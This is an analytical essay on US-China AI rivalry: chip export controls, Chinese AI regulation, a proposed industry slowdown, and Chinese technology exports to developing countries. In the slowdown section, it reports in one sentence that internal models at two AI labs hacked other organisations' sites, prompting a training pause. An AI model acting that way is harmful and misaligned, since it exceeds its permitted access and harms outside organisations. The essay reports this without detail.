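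The participants were right that China would be short of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B was then the closest Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips, but it reportedly performed worse in training, and Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips. The shortage has continued. In January, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, calculated that a new American rule could let China buy almost 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, more than twice what Chinese factories would probably make that year.

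The participants thought the chip shortage would make training and running models more expensive, and would especially hinder large-scale use. Chinese developers have nevertheless nearly caught up in model quality. The prediction about large-scale use could still be right, because a company can train an excellent model and lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it.

The participants' expectations about money are the hardest to judge. By August 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had approved more than 180 large language models for general use. Participants thought that so many developers were spreading capital and chips too thinly while venture capital was scarce, and that the industry would consolidate. The number of approved models is weak evidence for this, because it includes small models that never competed at the frontier. The participants also doubted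 that pooling resources behind a few labs would bring substantial returns. Four months after the memo, DeepSeek, a young lab financed by a hedge fund, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Its success shows that a shortage of venture capital need not stop a good lab, though not whether the rest of the industry is consolidating.

The memo's account of Chinese priorities still seems largely accurate. Participants expected China to use AI mainly to make industry more efficient, partly because its working-age population is shrinking. Dohmen cited a policy document in which seven ministries and government bodies called manufacturing the "main battlefield". She also said Chinese firms had installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots, compared with about 50,000 in Japan and 40,000 in the United States.

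Later writers also describe an emphasis on application. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Council's Technology Programs called it a notable feature of China's approach. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to the industry's constraints as well as to government policy. But the participants went too far when they contrasted the emphasis on application with a lack of interest in chatbots. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) records that DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January 2025.

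### Whether Chinese rules hinder developers

Workshop participants did not settle whether China's rules on what a model may say would hold developers back or whether complying with them would teach developers how to make models safer. They thought the first was more likely.

So far the evidence is against the claim that regulation holds back Chinese AI. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and judged that they had not dramatically slowed innovation. Regulators combine compulsory registration and testing of models with technical standards, and they keep revising the system. The gap in model quality has also nearly disappeared, which supports Carnegie's judgment. The rules may still do harm that such a comparison misses, for example to small companies that cannot afford to comply.

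Nobody can yet say whether the rules have made Chinese models safer. The Carnegie Endowment thought the United States might still lead in safety tests and safeguards, but that future advances could come from either country. A developer who can reliably censor a model's answers on forbidden political subjects has learned something about controlling its output, but perhaps nothing about whether it would deceive users or help with a cyberattack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove the restrictions.

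In 2023, Engelke and Weinstein wrote that China's AI rules were generally seen as more developed than those of Europe or the United States, but that analysts expected the state to enforce their protections for individuals selectively, if at all.

### DeepSeek and the argument over chip sales

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and it immediately became the main example in the debate over export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued against broad controls. It said Chinese engineers had responded to scarcity by using computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to impede, while costing American companies sales. A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to think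 DeepSeek had proved the controls futile.

R1 alone cannot show whether the controls worked, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built without them. A lab that does well with few chips might have done better with many. The episode fits Engelke and Weinstein's view that controls slow a rival without stopping it, but so would almost any outcome short of complete success or failure. Hub staff and fellows seem to have published little about DeepSeek.

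The Trump administration then began to loosen the controls. In the summer of 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes this as an attempt to return to the pre-October 2022 policy and keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium's analysts doubted it would work, because Beijing now wanted self-reliance. In January 2026 the administration approved sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Within days Chinese customs officers told agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to Reuters reports cited in Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026). Chinese officials also told technology firms not to buy it unless absolutely necessary.

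Opponents of the controls emphasize China's progress without American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. Quartz reported him as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals the spirit and government support to develop faster. Huang had a commercial interest in the matter, but the lost sales are the kind of cost that Engelke and Weinstein wanted officials to estimate in advance. ITIF argued more generally that Chinese companies fill the gap when American chips are absent.

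Beijing's own behaviour weakens this argument. If the Chinese government turns American chips away when Washington allows them, looser controls will not restore Nvidia's market or keep China dependent. ITIF answered that Beijing had preferred Chinese chips all along, and that the American ban had achieved what Beijing wanted. That may be right, but then allowing sales now would do less good than ITIF suggests.

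Supporters of the controls point to the amount of computing power at stake. The January rule capped exports of each chip to China at half of that chip's total US sales. It also required tests in an American laboratory, limits on who could use the chips, and a promise that American customers would not have to wait longer. CNAS judged these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable and warned that the sales would erode the main American advantage in AI. Phillips-Robins (2025) took a middle position in December in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, arguing that Trump could still preserve the American lead.

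The rule looks only partly calibrated by the standard of the Hub's strategy paper. It separates stronger chips from weaker ones and takes account of who uses them, as Engelke and Weinstein would want. But the 25 percent fee raises revenue and does nothing to prevent a Chinese military laboratory from using the chips.

In May 2026 Trump took Huang to meet Xi in Beijing. Reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 raised investors' hopes. In the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026), DFRLab's Thibaut said that the sales might never happen, because Chinese policymakers seemed ready to accept weaker chips for a time in return for safety from American pressure. She added that Beijing tolerated the existing controls partly because it expected no sudden escalation.

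In the same dispatch, the Hub's Melanie Hart focused on Trump's bargaining. She said his "biggest misstep" was giving the impression that the United States badly needed Beijing's favour, which encouraged Chinese officials to bargain harder. She thought the large group of business leaders he brought made matters worse. Matthew Kroenig of the Scowcroft Center was less troubled. He thought it was good that the summit had produced no breakthrough, because any he could imagine were either impossible or undesirable.

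### The proposed slowdown and the Trump–Xi talks

In July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, and they paused training while they strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its work. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down. In it, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

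Amodei had thus combined a policy that needs China's cooperation with one that aims to hold China back. China's commerce ministry seized on the second. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw containment behind both the calls for a slowdown and the opposition to them. American politicians made that reading easier to believe. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

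Chinese opinion was less uniform than the official response. In November, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that technology and policy experts in China, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

This is close to the second risk in the 2023 strategy paper, that rivalry would block agreement on norms for dangerous technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and says the contest has already impeded an international framework for AI safety. Others think pressure and talks can go together. Before the May summit, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, used *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* to recommend narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure". Engelke and Weinstein also wanted both controls and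 engagement, but they worried more about overreach.

The Atlantic Council published several pieces on the subject in the days before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Frederick Kempe wrote in his column, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), that the threat from frontier AI had to be at the top of the agenda. He was writing as the Council's president, so this is not a Hub position. Hart's preview of the meeting, *What to expect at the Trump-Xi summit in Washington* (2026), listed AI safety alongside Taiwan and trade as an important issue for the summit, but that does not amount to endorsing a slowdown.

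In *AI Safety*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted hardly any agreement on AI. There was some reason for doubt, since China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI after the May summit while the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks only because it feared it was losing, according to Asia Times (2026).

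The September meeting produced slightly more than pessimists had forecast. Axios reported that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Neither announcement commits an American or Chinese company to slow down, and the dispute over chips continues.

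## The Digital Silk Road and AI in developing countries, 2024–2026

The Hub and the Scowcroft Center were also studying the Global South, where the United States and China both want to sell technology. Their three-year project grew out of the Atlantic Council's partnership with Google. The Council says the project aims to counter China's overtures to developing countries and to help those countries improve their economies with technologies such as generative AI. These goals can conflict because developing countries find some of China's offers useful.

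*Toward a coherent framework for US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Engelke and Wong 2024) introduced the project in October 2024. Samantha Wong works at the Hub, and most of the project's papers are joint products of the Hub and the Scowcroft Center. Engelke and Wong admitted that there was no agreed way to measure China's technological presence in developing countries, only "a hodgepodge of measurements". A month later, in *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South*, Dohmen (2024) summarised a private workshop held in July and suggested measuring investment, infrastructure projects, local training data, agreements between governments, public opinion and price. None of these six measures would show how many people or firms use American or Chinese AI.

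All four of the project's memos acknowledge support from the Tides Foundation. Tides mostly passes on money from other donors, so the original donor may not be named.

### How the Digital Silk Road works

China announced the Digital Silk Road in 2015. A government that wants a mobile network or a data centre but lacks the money can get the equipment and a loan from China. Chinese officials and a company such as Huawei or ZTE put the package together, and a state lender such as the Export-Import Bank of China finances it, often at below-market interest rates. The contract often requires the borrower to spend the loan with particular Chinese firms. One company may build the fibre lines, the 5G network, the data centre and the software for public services, and hand over a ready-to-use system.

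Chinese suppliers reportedly charge 30 to 40 percent less than European and American ones. Huawei's equipment makes up about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Because 5G builds on the 4G equipment already in place, Engelke and Wong thought African countries would have little freedom to change suppliers.

Kenya had some freedom to choose its technology suppliers. In the early 2020s American officials urged it to drop Huawei on security grounds, according to *Developing an Africa-focused tech agenda for the United States to outcompete China* (Tucker, Matchett and colleagues, 2026). Huawei was cheaper than the Swedish, Finnish and South Korean alternatives, and Joseph Mucheru, then the telecommunications minister, had already said that his government wanted "value for money for our citizens". Kenya eventually combined Huawei's equipment with American systems.

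State loans only partly explain why Chinese companies do well. Transsion had 48 percent of the African phone market in 2025. Its cheap handsets have long-lasting batteries for places with unreliable power, and several SIM card slots for people who switch between prepaid plans. An American company could have made the same phones without help from a development bank.

### From networks to AI

The Atlantic Council's Global China Hub and Scowcroft Center launched the project's main report, *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*, in April 2025. In it, Cole McFaul and Engelke argue that China's past investment in networks gives its companies a head start in AI.

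The argument begins with the state-backed packages through which Huawei, ZTE and others built much of the digital infrastructure in poorer countries. AI needs that infrastructure because most people reach a model over a network, and a government that wants to keep sensitive data at home needs a local data centre. The company that built the networks and data centres can add AI to what it already sells, as Huawei has done with its cloud, public-service and "smart city" systems.

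Chinese developers also offer open-weight models that are free to download, some of them small enough to run on modest hardware, while a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude cost $20 a month. People who use a model generate data that the developer uses to improve it, and the better model attracts more users. McFaul and Engelke fear that this "flywheel" could strengthen Chinese firms until some countries have no real alternative to Chinese AI.

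The evidence for the first step comes from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. A language model picked out the projects in its records that seemed to involve information and communications technology, and a person then checked each one. The final set includes over 750 projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, each worth more than $1 million. Together they were worth more than $70 billion in 2021 dollars, an average of roughly $90 million each.

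For AI, McFaul and Engelke used a dataset from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that tracks the foreign activities of fifteen large Chinese technology companies. Huawei and ZTE account for just under 360 of the AI projects in Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, nearly 40 percent of the total. McFaul and Engelke take this as a sign that the network business leads to AI business.

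### Weak links

The first dataset is good evidence that China paid for a lot of digital infrastructure. The human check removed projects that the language model had wrongly included but couldn't recover any that the model had missed, so the true number of projects may be higher.

The evidence on what happened next is much weaker. The records end in 2021, and new lending had already fallen by then. China committed an average of $4 billion a year between 2006 and 2020, but announcements tapered off after that, and McFaul and Engelke say it is unclear whether they will recover. Huawei and ZTE have also earned a smaller share of their revenue outside China since 2019, though the pandemic and American sanctions make that hard to interpret. Some analysts think Ericsson and Nokia are gaining ground. Despite reporting all this, McFaul and Engelke conclude that Chinese network companies will "almost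 certainly" stay highly competitive for decades, which is more confidence than their figures justify.

Huawei and ZTE's share of the AI projects counted does not show that a country with a Huawei network is more likely to choose Chinese AI. They are two of the biggest Chinese technology exporters, so they would probably have a large share of almost any list of Chinese technology projects abroad. To find out whether the network matters, McFaul and Engelke would have had to compare countries that received a lot of Chinese network finance with otherwise similar countries that did not, and see which later adopted more Chinese AI, but they did not do this.

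A count of projects also does not measure use. A ministry may sign an agreement and never switch the system on, while a single successful app can reach millions of people without appearing in the data. Much of the growth that McFaul and Engelke describe took place in the 2010s, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of who will supply language models.

Open-weight models further weaken the link between networks and AI. A company in Nairobi can run DeepSeek's model on an American cloud service, and its neighbour can use ChatGPT over a Huawei network. Open-weight models also weaken the flywheel, because when someone runs a downloaded model on their own server, the developer does not automatically receive data about how they use it. Outside programmers may still help the developer by reporting faults and suggesting improvements, but this provides much less information than a stream of data from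 millions of customers. McFaul and Engelke present local use and the flywheel as two Chinese advantages, although local use largely deprives the flywheel of data.

The best evidence of lock-in in the project's papers is BYD's position in Colombia's electric bus market. BYD, a Chinese maker of electric vehicles, won contracts for fleets in several large Colombian cities in 2020. It now has 92 percent of the market, and further agreements cover the power systems for more than 1,500 buses. Wong, Matchett and Engelke (2026), in *A US tech agenda focused on Latin America*, reasonably conclude that Western firms will find it hard to win the next contract. But replacing a language model is usually far easier than rebuilding a bus depot, because it requires only some software changes and testing.

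### China's disadvantages

McFaul and Engelke acknowledge the obstacles Chinese AI companies face. American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, and Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has called the controls a major problem for his company. Chinese chips also use more energy for the same work, which raises the running costs of data centres where electricity is expensive. American AI developers have much more private investment than their Chinese competitors.

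The largest obstacle is the American lead in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive close to two-thirds of the world's spending on cloud computing, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei receive less than a tenth. Many businesses use AI through a cloud service, so American companies have a customer base of their own to build on. However, rich countries do most of this spending, so the global figures don't show who leads in countries such as Zambia or Peru.

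McFaul and Engelke also write that there is little evidence of top American AI companies focusing on emerging markets, but their own examples suggest otherwise. Amazon's cloud division had announced $1.7 billion of investment in Africa, and Google was running a programme for AI start-ups in Latin America. In September 2024 eight American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the State Department in promising more than $100 million to help other countries with computing power, skills and local data. Dohmen had also described a $1 billion investment in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Announced projects may never be carried out, but this applies equally to the Chinese projects in the count.

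### Values and surveillance

In October 2023 Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. It calls on countries that supply AI to respect their customers' sovereignty and obey local laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. McFaul and Engelke contrast it with the American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, which concentrates on civil liberties. The documents have different purposes, since the American one was guidance for the United States and the Chinese one is addressed to foreign governments. Even so, the difference in emphasis matters, because a supplier that promises to obey local laws is also promising to obey local censorship laws.

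China took a similar message to the United Nations, the G77 group of developing countries and the BRICS group. Participants in Dohmen's workshop said that Beijing talks mainly about helping countries build AI and treats Western-style rules as an obstacle to development. They thought this neglected civil society and ethical standards. A government with few AI engineers and little computing power may still find China's offer more attractive. In September 2024, fifty-three African countries signed a declaration with China that covers the development and security of AI. China and the United States do agree on some AI issues. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and they have co-sponsored UN resolutions on AI.

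McFaul and Engelke also asked DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o1 what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and about criticism of China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. DeepSeek-V3 refused to answer either question, even for users outside China, while o1 answered both. The refusals are unsurprising because Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "the core values of socialism". But applying Chinese censorship to a user in Nairobi is hard to reconcile with an initiative that promises to respect other countries' sovereignty.

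The test was small, with only two questions, both about events inside China. Users in Africa or Latin America would find it more useful to know whether the model gives slanted answers about Chinese loans, Chinese mines or a local politician who criticises Beijing, which McFaul and Engelke did not test.

Surveillance exports are the more serious concern. Chinese "Safe City" systems combine cameras with AI that analyses the footage. A 2019 investigation found that Huawei engineers had helped Zambian officials use Chinese technology to monitor political opponents. Engelke and Wong cite the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reported that Chinese firms had trained African police in advanced surveillance, including how to suppress political opposition.

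The effect of Chinese technology exports seems to depend on who buys them. McFaul and Engelke acknowledge evidence that these exports have had limited impact in democracies, while they may help autocrats suppress dissent. This is plausible, since courts, newspapers and opposition parties can stop a government from turning cameras on its critics. It also suggests that Washington should worry less about whether a country buys from Huawei and more about what its police may legally do with the system, since they could misuse cameras from any country.

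### What the workshops in 2025 found

In November 2025 the Hub and the Scowcroft Center held a workshop in Bogotá with Colombian officials, academics and people from the technology industry. Participants said that Colombia did not want to be drawn into the rivalry between the United States and China, and that its companies would buy from whoever offered good products at a low price.

Chinese firms usually have the advantage on price. Colombian law requires competitive bidding for public contracts, with cost as a central criterion, and Chinese state support helps these firms bid low. Participants also described asking Washington and American companies for investment, being turned down, and then going to China. American companies often consider the Colombian market too small. They invest more in Colombia than anyone else, but mostly in established industries such as mining and manufacturing.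 Participants regarded Beijing as the more reliable partner because its policies do not change with each election. They worried about Chinese theft of intellectual property, and Wong and colleagues add that Colombians also have doubts about how American companies treat their data.

These are the views of a selected group, and their stories about rejected requests are anecdotes. But their view that price is important is consistent with the Kenyan case.

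A virtual workshop on Africa followed in December. Three of the four people who wrote it up belong to the Scowcroft Center, and Wong is again the only one from the Hub. Tucker and colleagues say that the United States has spent too much effort "scolding" African countries about China and too little investing in them. They see the closure of the US Agency for International Development as an opportunity for companies to engage with Africa based on expected returns. The Bogotá workshop gives a reason to doubt that companies will do so. If American companies think Colombia, the fourth-largest economy in Latin America, offers too little profit, many smaller African markets are unlikely to attract them without public money. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the shift would need continued government finance, and they point to Congress's recent renewal of the US Development Finance Corporation,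 which invests in poorer countries.

### Advice to Washington

The 2025 report makes three main recommendations. American companies should design products for poorer markets, ideally with local organisations such as Deep Learning Indaba, which promotes AI development in Africa. The US government should work with allies, because it is unlikely to match Chinese spending alone; the United States, Japan and Australia already jointly fund networks in the Pacific. The government should also compete with China at every level, from cables and mobile networks to cloud services and AI models. McFaul and Engelke support this last recommendation with Luong's warning about the 6 GHz band.

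In *The Other AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) propose a more selective approach that begins with cloud services and models, where American companies are strong. They would reform the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation to help sell these products. They warn that developing countries may ignore American complaints about China if the United States offers nothing concrete, and that the Trump administration has dismantled many of the institutions that used to make such offers.

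Carnegie's order of priorities is more convincing. The United States has no mobile network equipment maker of its own to promote, so competing in that market means helping European and South Korean firms win contracts. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* acknowledges this and recommends that Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung take part in the American AI Exports Program, the government's scheme for selling American AI abroad. Including them may be worthwhile for security reasons, but it would not by itself get anyone to use an American AI model.

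Conrad Tucker and Engelke, both of the Scowcroft Center, wrote the project's strategy paper, *Technology and the Global South*, which came out on 28 September 2026. The Hub joined the Atlantic Council's launch. According to the Atlantic Council's *GeoStrategy Initiative Analysis and Events*, they argue that the United States must strengthen its technological engagement with countries across the Global South to win the competition for scientific and technological leadership. The project had started from much the same belief in 2024. Deciding what Washington would pay for is harder, since the workshops suggest that goodwill will not make up for a much higher price.

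### Countries that want their own AI

Many governments would rather not depend on either China or the United States for AI. In July 2024, as Brazil announced $4 billion of public investment in supercomputing, President Lula asked why a country of 200 million people should rely on AI from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan. The idea that a country should have the infrastructure to train and run models itself is known as "sovereign AI". *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, February 2026) describes governments from Nairobi to Jakarta reshaping their digital strategies to strengthen AI at home.

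In Delhi in 2026, the White House science adviser spoke of supporting other countries' AI sovereignty, according to Wicker's *Betting on Billions of Builders*. But the administration also wants these countries to buy a complete set of American chips, models and software. ITIF's *What It Will Take to Bring the Global South* (2025) says they will need local skills and dependable access to American technology if they are to stay with it. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that export controls aimed at China may also keep technology from developing countries and push them towards Chinese suppliers.

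Open-weight models suit a government that wants control, because it can keep a copy that no foreign company can switch off. Participants in Dohmen's 2024 workshop noticed that China was offering model weights to every country. In a July 2026 article for the GeoTech Center, not the Hub, Ivan Ferrari argued that "the best AI you can own is Chinese" and that the West should respond with better open models. The article is listed in the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues & Analyses*. His argument concerns the models' availability, and it is harder to say how many people in developing countries use them.

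The project's two 2026 memos show that Chinese companies are well placed to gain users for their AI models, but neither includes a count of those users. Chinese brands sell about 60 percent of Latin America's smartphones, many of them with AI features, and early in 2026 Colombian officials signed agreements with Beijing that include the use of AI in telecommunications. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese AI is reaching these markets through phones and networks, but weak evidence about the use of chatbots and other language models, since the owner of a Xiaomi phone can install ChatGPT. Even download figures would leave much uncertain, because anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it without telling its developer.

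Developing countries also have a growing choice of suppliers. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) reported in October that India and the Gulf states were expanding their technology offers to these countries. Microsoft's investment in Kenya with an Emirati partner was an early example. A government with several suppliers can bargain over price and data, and it has less reason to rely on either Washington or Beijing for everything.
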